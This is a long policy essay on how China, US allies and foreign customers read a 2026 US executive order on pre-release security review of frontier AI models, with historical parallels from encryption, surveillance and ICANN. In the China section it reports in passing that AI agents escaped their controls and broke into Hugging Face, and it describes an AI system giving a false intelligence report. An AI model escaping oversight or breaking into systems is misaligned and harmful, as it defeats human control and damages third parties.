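Timing won't show whether the review changed China's policy either. Mythos helped prompt the American order, and Chen named Mythos as a threat to China. If China tightens its controls further in 2027, it will have done so after the review, but both governments may have been responding to the same model.

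The best-documented case of Chinese leaders changing AI policy after an American shock also involved capabilities and chips. In late 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced processors, and weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed Chinese officials how far behind their companies were. In April 2023 the internet regulator still proposed very strict rules for generative AI, but by July it had softened them after objections from scholars and quiet lobbying by companies. The Carnegie Endowment links the change to the technology gap, the chip controls and a weak economy. It sees a longer cycle in which the party loosens control when China feels technologically vulnerable and tightens it when China feels strong. On that view, how Chinese leaders rate their own models would help predict whether they change course.

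### Whether review could reassure Beijing

Whether a larger role for the American state would frighten China, as the worry assumes, depends on what China fears. Bringing security agencies closer to the best models is bad news if China fears an American attack. But if it fears an accident, it is better off with an American government that knows what its companies have built. The Tribune mentions that in July, OpenAI agents that had escaped their controls broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have wanted someone in Washington who could quickly say what they were and whether they had acted on anybody's orders.

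Both fears probably exist in Beijing, in different offices. Chen runs the ministry responsible for catching foreign spies and writes about attacks on infrastructure. He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of trade talks, is discussing AI risks with the Americans. Jervis's warning applies here too, so it would be a mistake to look for a single Chinese reading of the review.

American safety measures also often come with a promise to stay ahead of China. When The Indian Express asked Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, in September about Amodei's call for slower development and tighter chip controls, Zhao expected Beijing to weigh both the safety benefits and the competitive consequences of such ideas. Beijing would judge the review the same way, as Trump set it up to improve security while keeping the American lead.

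At least one writer in the Chinese press, Gilad Abiri, wants developers to have more duties before release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 2026 opinion article for Caixin, he argued that an incident-reporting arrangement helps only after something has gone wrong, and proposed that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### What the AI dialogue has produced

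Trump and Xi agreed in May to start talks on AI, weeks before Trump signed the order, so the review cannot have prompted the talks. The first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that He and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, lead the dialogue, and that the two sides exchanged views on AI's risks and benefits. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments announced an eight-point consensus that included the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

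In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, an essay carried by Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled two questions about the hotline: who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and whether one country can set the threshold for reporting alone. The US trade representative had also kept chip controls, the American policy China complains about most, off the agenda.

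Wang thinks a near miss explains the urgency. CNN reported on 18 September that American analysts had received a false report from an AI system in the spring that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed that the report was baseless. Neither government has connected this to the talks. Wang infers the link from the dates, but the inference is weakened because the leaders had already agreed to talk in May, four months before CNN's story came out.

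On 10 November Bessent brought pre-release testing of advanced models into the dialogue, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for it (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If American officials do explain their review to Chinese counterparts, China will have a better account of it than the American public has, since the framework remains unpublished.

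When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed AI should not be allowed to launch major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations the agreement covers or how anyone would check compliance. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

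Trump's remarks that week would have been hard for Chinese officials to interpret. VOA reports that at the summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported beforehand that the second session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December, and it is not known whether the American side described its review or whether the Chinese side asked about it.

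## Would other governments and customers trust American AI less?

Governments outside the United States and China have mostly welcomed the idea of testing AI models before release, and several want to take part. Their anger in June was about the order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, not about testing. No government or large customer appears to have given the review as a reason for buying less American AI. Chinese open-weight models are gaining ground abroad, but they already were in 2025, and the people who choose them mostly cite price and control.

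### How other countries read the review

Two weeks after Trump signed the order, Shigeru Kitamura, a former head of Japan's National Security Secretariat, wrote about it in the business magazine *Toyo Keizai*. He saw it as a distinctly American realism that stresses national security while preserving as much innovation as possible. He also expected that this attempt to do both would influence AI policy around the world. A retired security official was unlikely to object to the NSA's involvement, so his approval is weak evidence of what Japanese customers think, though better evidence of what the kind of people who advise allied governments think.

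Foreign news reports were less consistent. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News said in a headline that technology companies "must" share their models with the government 30 days early, but the article itself called the arrangement voluntary. Anyone who read only the headline would have thought the arrangement was close to state direction. The German site The Decoder asked "How voluntary is voluntary?" and pointed out that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had already shown that Washington was willing to apply pressure.

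The most senior foreign comment came from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June. "We test planes before flying them," she said, according to Reuters, and she praised US moves to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly. The Greek site To Manifesto reported that she mentioned voluntary US checks led by the commerce secretary and said the EU had similar goals, backed by legal safeguards. That description fits CAISI's older agreements better than the June order, which put the security agencies in charge, so even a friendly and well-briefed leader may have missed the NSA's new role.

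She also had a reason to be polite, because she was asking for access to American models at a lunch that Trump attended. President Emmanuel Macron of France, who was asking for the same thing, was blunter. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their response, the cut-off, as "strictly nationalist".

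Since then allies have mainly worried about being left out of the testing. In October reports appeared that the White House had restricted Britain's early access to new models, and Britain's AI minister had to confirm that the country would keep it, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. Japan is revising its national AI plan so that its own safety institute can evaluate the latest models, and it wants developers and foreign agencies to help it get them early. The Korean newspaper Asia Today adds that Tokyo intends to use the results to press makers of IT products to fix their software faster. Governments would be unlikely to ask to join the testing if they believed Washington's involvement had tainted the models.

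The White House accord of 29 September further complicated foreign perceptions of US AI policy, because it produced headlines about too little government control. Euronews ran *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026), and Hürriyet Daily News in Turkey ran *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). A European who follows AI only casually has probably heard more about American companies supervising themselves than about NSA oversight.

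### The reaction to the June suspension

The June order against Anthropic kept its newest models from foreign customers for more than two weeks and drew a far stronger response. The European Commission said within two days that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the episode further showed why Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty, meaning its ability to manage without foreign suppliers.

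European politicians of most persuasions agreed. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying Politico, said the lesson for Europe was that the US government had, for the first time, cut off Europeans' access to a leading American technology. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could end overnight. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister running for president, proposed a Buy European Tech Act. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that the suspension had given Europe's plans for technological independence "fresh urgency".

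Researchers disagree about what Europe could do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models, chips and computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe could not match Mythos or Fable 5 even with the money. He would have Europe secure access through contracts, tie it to investment in data centres and back it with credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says the French developer Mistral has "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacks the data centres and power stations a new competitor would need. If Röttger and Geiping are right, many European customers will keep buying American models they no longer trust, and sales figures will understate the damage.

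Macron warned the Americans that nobody would buy their AI if buyers feared it could be shut off at any moment, as Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, raised the same fear at the summit. The leaders discussed letting countries or companies become "trusted partners" with access to advanced American models, but reached no agreement. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* notes that Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 to about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, in sectors such as energy, water and health. The order therefore took a defensive tool away from the kind of organisations the review was designed to help.

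#### Decisions that cite the suspension

India made the most concrete change. Anthropic had given Mythos to several Indian government bodies, including the national computer emergency response team (CERT-In) and the centre that protects critical infrastructure, but the American restrictions ended their access. CERT-In then set up a "war room" to look for vulnerabilities with other models. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, rated those models at 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capability. Aryan, in *Cert-In War Room To Work On Frontier AI Models*, describes this work as a rehearsal for when India regains access to the best models.

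Krishnan still wanted to join Anthropic's programme but said "we cannot wait for that process", according to Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*. The newspaper also found that Indian companies were considering two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Experts in the article expected that companies that switched would not return quickly, because switching back would require new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. A supplier can therefore lose a customer for years after an interruption of a few weeks.

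Other measures that look like responses were already under way. The Commission had published its plans for technological sovereignty about a week before the suspension. Within days of the June order on the review, Canada announced a plan to help middle powers build an alternative to the large AI companies, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. That was too soon for either American decision to have prompted the plan. Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The suspension gave European and Canadian leaders a better argument for things they already wanted to do, and it may have led to some larger budgets.

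### Losing access compared with being reviewed

The clearest comparison comes from the European Commission, which treated the suspension and American testing as different things even though it was dealing with the same administration. In the week after the suspension, its spokesman protested about the lost access on 14 June, and its president praised American testing three days later. Under earlier agreements, American officials had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2024, and no foreign customer is known to have left over it.

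Foreign customers have more reason to worry about a withdrawal order than about pre-release testing. A hospital in Lyon that uses Fable 5 to check its software loses the tool if American officials order the developer to withdraw it, but loses nothing if they test the model for a month before launch. The hospital can also see that the tool has stopped working, whereas nobody outside the review can tell whether testing changed a model. If officials did weaken a model, or kept a flaw secret for their own use, customers might distrust the review much more once they found out.

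The two policies are harder to separate in press coverage. Japan Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review* reported on 30 June that both OpenAI and Anthropic had restricted their models "following cybersecurity reviews by the Trump administration". This treats an export-control order and a restricted launch as the same kind of event, so a reader could reasonably conclude that American reviews end with foreigners losing access.

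The suspension therefore did more visible damage to trust than the review has, probably by a wide margin. It also reduced trust in the review itself. A second suspension would reduce that trust further, especially if officials based it on something they found during the 30 days.

### Experiments on Chinese messages and on whataboutism

Chinese government messages could also shift opinion abroad. The political scientist Daniel Mattingly and colleagues tested the effect of such messages in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" is Superior* (2024). They recruited about 6,000 people in 19 countries on six continents and randomly assigned them to watch real videos from Chinese state media, real videos from the US government, a mix of both, or unrelated material.

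About 16 percent of the group that saw neither government's videos preferred China's political model to America's, compared with about 54 percent of those who watched the Chinese videos. The Chinese videos also strengthened the belief that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. When people watched both countries' videos, the American ones were less persuasive.

The effect was measured right after participants watched the videos, and an effect of that size probably shrinks with time. Outside an experiment, most people in Kenya or Chile see Chinese state television only if they choose to. The videos also praised China and included no claim of anything resembling state direction in the United States. None was about AI, and nobody asked the participants which supplier they would buy from.

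The experiment suggests that the self-promotion Wong and Fedasiuk describe in China's AI diplomacy could win people over without any accusation against the United States. They warn that cheap Chinese models could also entrench Chinese technical standards. Canceling the US review would not make China's message or its models less attractive.

Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin studied how Americans respond to whataboutism, which is answering a criticism by pointing out that the critic has done the same, in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024). They showed about 2,500 American adults reports in which the United States criticised another country, and some participants also read that country's reply about American misdeeds. The reply cut approval of the American position from about 56 percent to 38 percent, and support for sanctions from about 59 percent to 49 percent.

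Replies that cited an American misdeed worked better when it was recent and similar to the one under criticism. Which country replied made little difference, and answers from US officials often failed to undo the effect. A Chinese reply that cited the review might well meet both conditions. China's own record would not weaken the reply, at least with Americans, and saying that the review is voluntary might do little to repair the harm.

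But Chow and Levin measured whether Americans supported their own government's criticism and sanctions, not whether an Indonesian bank would still buy from OpenAI. Their result is most relevant to the propaganda claim, since it shows that an accusation of hypocrisy could weaken American support for measures against Chinese AI companies. It is much weaker evidence about trust abroad. Neither experiment tested an accusation about AI review on a foreign audience, though such a study would be cheap to run.

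### Polling on who should regulate AI

In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China, according to *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). A median of 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

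The EU's lead is partly home advantage, since nine of the 25 countries are members. Even so, the EU, which has the strictest published rules, came out well ahead of the US, which had just promised to leave companies alone. This is some evidence against the idea that foreigners see oversight as a warning sign. It doesn't show that oversight would raise the US's scores, because people may trust the EU for reasons unrelated to AI, and those who trust a government tend to trust its regulation.

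Pew finished its interviews more than a year before Trump signed the order, so the figures are a baseline and cannot show any effect of the review or the suspension. They suggest that Washington already had little trust to lose in many countries. China had even less, so a customer who gives up on American AI has a reason to look for a domestic or European supplier before a Chinese one.

### Who uses Chinese models, and why

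Chinese models have spread much further than trust in China has, so customers' behaviour seems to differ from their opinions. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models from many companies, analysed its traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in *State of AI* (2025). Chinese open-weight models made up about 1 percent of weekly use in late 2024 and almost 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, with an average of about 13 percent over the year. Developers who use OpenRouter compare models more than most customers do, so China's share of the whole market is lower than these figures. The rise came before the review existed, which makes its timing more useful than its size.

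American companies have also chosen Chinese models. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called very good, fast and cheap. The US had no new review of AI models at the time, so Airbnb was not protesting against one. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Qwen, after earlier versions had used American models. The programme said it was interested in how well the model handled the region's languages.

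Indian buyers give similar reasons. Jaspreet Bindra, a consultant whom Financial Express interviewed, said GLM-5.2 and Qwen could run much more cheaply on Indian hardware, without recurring fees to a foreign supplier, and that companies could adapt them completely. He also warned that Washington might read widespread adoption as a geopolitical signal. In October, Krishnan gave a different reason for preferring open models, saying that proprietary ones risked transferring Indian data abroad and learning from it, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. This distrust would apply to any closed model run on foreign servers, reviewed or not.

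Control of the software also explains how a country can distrust Beijing and still use Chinese models. Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app early in 2025, and Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices, largely because of where users' data might go. A company that downloads the model and runs it on its own computers avoids that problem, and no foreign government can switch the copy off. The model may still have hidden flaws or give politically shaped answers.

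People do seem to turn to Chinese products when they lose access to American ones. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 percent of the market in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, where American services are restricted or hard to get. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and its estimates depend on its own data, but the pattern is consistent with people using whatever is available.

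The review could help Chinese developers in another way. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release. Former Biden adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Axios that this could help Chinese open-source companies, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Both were describing an uneven burden on developers, and neither suggested that foreigners distrusted reviewed models.

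The exemption also offers a way to detect that distrust. American open-weight models don't go through the review either, so a customer who objected only to the NSA could switch to one. If the review were driving customers away, American open-weight models should gain customers from American closed ones. If only Chinese models gained, that would suggest customers were switching because of price or quality.

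### Whether testing could increase trust

Von der Leyen's comparison with aircraft is the best short argument that a visible review would instead make American models easier to sell. Airlines abroad buy Boeings partly because an American regulator has certified them. Some survey evidence suggests a similar effect in AI. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as monitoring, human oversight or independent verification.

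Poll respondents who say they value independent checks may not have paid for them. The review also lacks most of what makes aircraft certification persuasive abroad. US aviation regulators publish their requirements, and their European counterparts can ask to see the evidence. The review's framework and results are secret, and people outside the United States are unlikely to see the NSA as an independent verifier.

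Aviation also shows how foreign confidence in an American regulator can fail. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and then the EU grounded the aircraft before the Federal Aviation Administration did. Investigators later criticised how much of the certification work the agency had left to Boeing. Foreign regulators had worried that the state was too close to the company because its regulator deferred to the manufacturer. A foreign buyer could have the same doubt about an AI review that the developers helped to design.

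Some governments and developers want a more open arrangement. At the G7 summit, Sam Altman called for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of risks. The G7 Research Group found that the leaders agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and intended to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation. Japan's revised plan pursues both by seeking early access to foreign models and less dependence on models from particular countries or companies, according to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*. Joint testing might make American models more acceptable to such a government without ending its wish for a domestic alternative.

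### Has any government copied the review?

No government appears to have cited the US review as its model for approving AI systems, or as an excuse for doing so. India comes closest. NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law* reports that officials preparing the law were likely to discuss "a vetting process before it rolls out" as one option. The article calls American experience a possible reference point, but the experience it describes is the June suspension. The officials also said that the United States had used executive powers in the absence of legislation, whereas India would need a law.

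The Indian Express' *Why US President Donald Trump has issued order seeking oversight* presented the American order as similar to something India had already tried. In 2024, India's IT ministry told AI platforms to seek permission before launching "under-testing, unreliable" services, then withdrew the instruction two weeks later after criticism from the industry.

India has not yet published its new proposals. A minister had promised a consultation paper by early November, but officials were revising it in December to reflect recent advances in AI and cryptography, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*. The officials said they had studied other countries' approaches and would leave detailed rules to each sector's regulator. Industry figures have urged the government not to copy the September accord. The head of the software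 trade body Nasscom wanted India to write its own safety agreements, and an analyst at Counterpoint Research wanted outside agencies to test models before public release, according to ETV Bharat.

Most rules in other countries that resemble the US review predate it. Britain's safety institute was testing American models in 2024, and the EU has imposed duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. Von der Leyen compared the American checks with Europe's existing goals and did not propose adopting them. In November Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told an AI security meeting hosted by France that international cooperation was indispensable, but her government declined to sign the closing document. Its chief spokesman said it was too early to settle on any particular approach, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported.

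## How has the United States answered such suspicions before, and what could it do now?

In three cases since 1993, foreign governments and customers suspected the US government of controlling American technology companies. Each time, officials first gave an assurance that a programme was voluntary, that surveillance was lawful, or that the government's role was merely clerical, but this persuaded few people abroad. Suspicion eased most where the government gave up a power altogether. American statements about AI oversight since 2023 have been aimed mostly at Americans, and the 2026 review relies on the kind of assurance that failed in the earlier cases.

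### The Clipper chip and encryption exports, 1993 to 2000

The Clipper chip scrambled telephone calls but left a way for the police to listen. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split between two bodies. An officer authorized to wiretap a call would collect both halves and decode it. The White House announced the chip on 16 April 1993. Its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called the chip part of "a voluntary program" to improve privacy while meeting the needs of law enforcement.

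Much of this resembles the 2026 review. The NSA developed the encryption algorithm, which stayed classified, while the civilian agency NIST prepared the public standard. The president's order, *Presidential Directive Authorizing the Clipper Initiative* (1993), was also confidential until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained it through the Freedom of Information Act. Critics asked for openness from the first day, when the professional association CPSR issued *Computer Professionals Call for Public Debate on New Government Encryption Initiative* (1993).

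In July John Podesta, a White House official, answered 114 questions from a privacy working group. He wrote that use of the chip was voluntary and that the algorithm had to stay secret, mainly because publishing it would let people use it without handing over keys and would give America's adversaries a very strong cipher. But in April the White House had declined to rule out legal limits on other encryption if Clipper failed, calling that "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. So people had reason to doubt that the programme would stay voluntary.

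The government did let five outside experts study the algorithm, and they found no weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a weakness in the system around it that let a user forge the data identifying the chip, and so keep the encryption while locking out the police. By then the administration had finished its policy review, which the White House (1994) said had confirmed the need to preserve wiretaps. The administration had also chosen NIST and an office of the Treasury to hold the keys. A foreign ministry that bought a Clipper phone would therefore have left its keys with two American agencies. Few customers outside the US government wanted one, and in July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told a member of Congress that the administration would look at alternatives with unclassified algorithms and private key holders.

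Export controls did more harm abroad. Until the end of 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys. A French researcher broke one in eight days in 1995. Lotus, which made a popular e-mail program, won permission to export longer keys by giving the NSA a way to recover part of each one. Lotus announced this in 1996, but the following year a Swedish newspaper caused a scandal by reporting that members of parliament and tax officials were using the product. Disclosure had not made the arrangement acceptable, because the Swedes objected to the NSA's access itself.

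The US government also tried to persuade other rich countries to adopt key escrow, as the deposit of keys was called, but the OECD declined to endorse it in its 1997 guidelines on cryptography. Meanwhile, foreign competitors multiplied, and in June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the Clinton administration largely gave up and let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers abroad after a one-time technical review.

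That last condition is the most useful part of this history for judging a review of AI models. Companies still had to show many products to the government before exporting them, and sent their filings to an office at the NSA as well as to the Commerce Department. Foreign customers kept buying American software in large quantities. They had refused products that let American agencies read their messages or that American rules had deliberately weakened. The comparison is imperfect, because an encryption filing consists mostly of documents, while an AI review gives officials a working model. But it suggests that foreign customers can accept NSA inspection if they don't think it changes the product.

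### The surveillance disclosures of 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. The first reports said the agency had direct access to the servers of nine American companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple. The companies denied it, and later evidence showed that they had handed over data from particular accounts under legal orders. That distinction mattered a great deal to the companies, because it meant they had not let the state into their systems at will, but it was much less reassuring to a German manufacturer worried about its e-mail.

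The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted in August 2013 that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion in business over three years. Forrester, a research firm, estimated that the wider industry could lose as much as $180 billion, but later cut that figure sharply.

Some customers did leave. Cisco, which makes network equipment, reported that autumn that orders had fallen by 18 percent in China, 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia, although its executives blamed surveillance for only part of this. The German government ended a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon in 2014. But Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3.1 billion in 2013 to $7.9 billion in 2015, and European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research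 Group. American companies might have grown even faster without the leaks. Still, the 2013 forecasts of lost sales were far too high, and forecasts of AI sales lost to a perception of state direction could be too.

The lasting damage came through the courts, which could act on foreign distrust. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which thousands of companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States, and in July 2020 it struck down the replacement.

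#### Two American answers

President Barack Obama's first answer, in January 2014, was Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28). It required American intelligence agencies to respect people's privacy whatever their nationality. It also limited the use of data collected in bulk to six purposes, such as countering terrorism and espionage, and prohibited spying to give American companies a commercial advantage. The government also allowed companies to publish roughly how many secret orders they had received.

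PPD-28 was a real limit, but the Court of Justice found in 2020 that it gave Europeans no rights they could assert against American authorities in court. Executive Order 14409 has the same weakness, since nobody can enforce it in court.

President Joe Biden tried to fix this with Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. It required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and created a way for people in approved countries to complain. An official in the intelligence director's office investigates first. The complainant can then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies. A special advocate argues the complainant's side, because the complainant never learns whether any surveillance took place.

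The European Commission approved data transfers again in July 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025. Washington had persuaded a sceptical foreign institution without publishing its intelligence methods, a useful precedent for a review that depends on classified tests. But doing so took nine years and two defeats, and the arrangement still rests on an order that any president can revoke. In January 2025 Trump removed the Democratic members of the board that monitors part of the arrangement, which left the board with too few members to act.

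### Handing over the internet's naming system, 2014 to 2016

The internet needs one master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, has coordinated that list since 1998. Until 2016 it did so under contract to the US Commerce Department, which also had to authorise each change.

American officials described the role as clerical, and in practice it nearly always was. But other governments saw that the United States could in theory remove a country's domain from the internet. Their one good example of political influence came from 2005, when the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay a new .xxx domain for pornography after American conservatives protested. ICANN did not approve the domain until 2011. China, Russia and others wanted to move such functions to the United Nations, and the Snowden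 leaks gave them a better argument.

On 14 March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role in overseeing the internet's domain name system. It asked ICANN to gather proposals from companies, engineers, governments and civil society. Any replacement had to keep the system secure and open, and the department ruled out one led by governments or an intergovernmental organisation. These conditions let the United States give up its power without handing it to the states that had complained most.

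The process took two and a half years and was politically difficult. For a time, Congress barred the department from spending money on the handover. Senator Ted Cruz campaigned against what he called an internet giveaway, and four states sued. A federal judge refused to stop the transfer, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. Under ICANN's new rules, the wider internet community can remove the board, and an independent panel can review ICANN's decisions.

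In 2022, after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains. ICANN refused within days, although the United States firmly supported Ukraine. That refusal was more persuasive evidence of ICANN's independence than a decade of official statements. The handover ended the US government oversight that critics had pointed to, but it did not end the dispute, because China and Russia still want a larger role for governments and ICANN is still subject to American courts and sanctions.

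An AI review cannot follow this example fully, since no government is likely to let an international non-profit hold its classified hacking tests. But the case shows that a power can harm US interests even when officials hardly ever use it. The commerce secretary's power to switch off a model for foreigners is much more alarming than the old power over domain names, and officials have used it within the past six months.

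### What American AI policy has told people abroad

The first modern American statement on testing AI models before release had a foreign audience. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily committed at the White House to test their models internally and externally before release. In its announcement, the White House listed 20 governments it had consulted, including Japan, Germany, Kenya and Brazil, and presented the commitments as a step towards an international framework.

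Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (White House, 2023), issued that October, was mostly domestic, with long sections on workers, consumers and civil rights. But in one of its eight principles, the administration promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute in London, during the British government's AI summit.

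The order's reporting duties drew opposition at home. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report their plans, security measures and safety test results. The duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. In January 2024 a free-market group sued for records explaining why the administration had invoked emergency powers, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024). The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports that September but never finished it, and the duties lost their basis when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

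The new administration then told foreign audiences that it opposed control of AI by other governments and international bodies. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship, and that countries should be wary of buying technology from authoritarian states. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. Neither speech limited Washington's ability to restrict foreign customers' access, and such restrictions turned out to be the risk those customers faced.

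In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, a complaint aimed at the Biden administration and its supporters. The announcement also gave CAISI the tasks of resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and looking for back doors and covert influence in adversaries' models. This sent foreign buyers a mixed message, because the same small office was supposed to both measure American models impartially and argue for them.

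The no-licensing clause of June 2026 came from a domestic dispute between industry's allies and officials who wanted a mandatory review. Executive Order 14409 does not address foreign customers or mention US allies. Its text in the Federal Register states that American cybersecurity policy should enhance "our global AI dominance", a phrase unlikely to reassure foreign customers.

The September accord was also intended for an American audience. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the White House meeting was meant to address the public's fears about AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A pact under which companies police themselves is also a good reply to anyone who thinks Washington runs them, but officials did not present it that way.

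| Measure | Main audience | What shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Americans and foreign governments | Announcement listed 20 governments consulted |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Mostly Americans | One of eight principles concerned other countries |
| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Foreign governments and buyers | Warned against foreign rules and authoritarian suppliers |
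| Renaming of the AI Safety Institute, June 2025 | Mostly Americans; also foreign regulators | Attacked earlier US policy and foreign regulation |
| No-licensing clause, June 2026 | American developers and their allies in government | Came out of an internal dispute over a mandatory review |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The American public | Meeting addressed Americans' fears |

None of the measures in the table was meant to convince foreigners that the American government does not direct its AI companies. The closest is the treasury secretary's plan to discuss model testing with China, which would be a private exchange between officials.

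### The dispute over secrecy

The White House has given no public reason for keeping the framework secret, so the arguments for secrecy have come from others. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not answer when a reporter asked for a reason.

A column in Semafor makes the best attempt, arguing that nobody should suspect the government of hiding a serious safety test because no such test exists yet. Aviation took decades to become safe, and AI evaluation is at about the stage flying had reached in the 1920s. On this view, the real purpose of the review is to give the government early knowledge of a model's offensive and defensive abilities, which could have strategic value and which a government would want to keep private.

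Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen) that the security community has "no established tradecraft" for judging systems whose abilities change with every update. A model that looks harmless alone may become a capable hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. If officials published a method for judging models today, they might have to replace it within months, and developers could tune their models to it in the meantime.

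The second half would worry a foreign customer more than the secrecy does. If the main benefit of the review is an early look at offensive capabilities, foreigners who suspect the NSA of wanting new hacking tools are right. An American official could not use this defence in Berlin, and it would confirm what Chinese security officials already fear.

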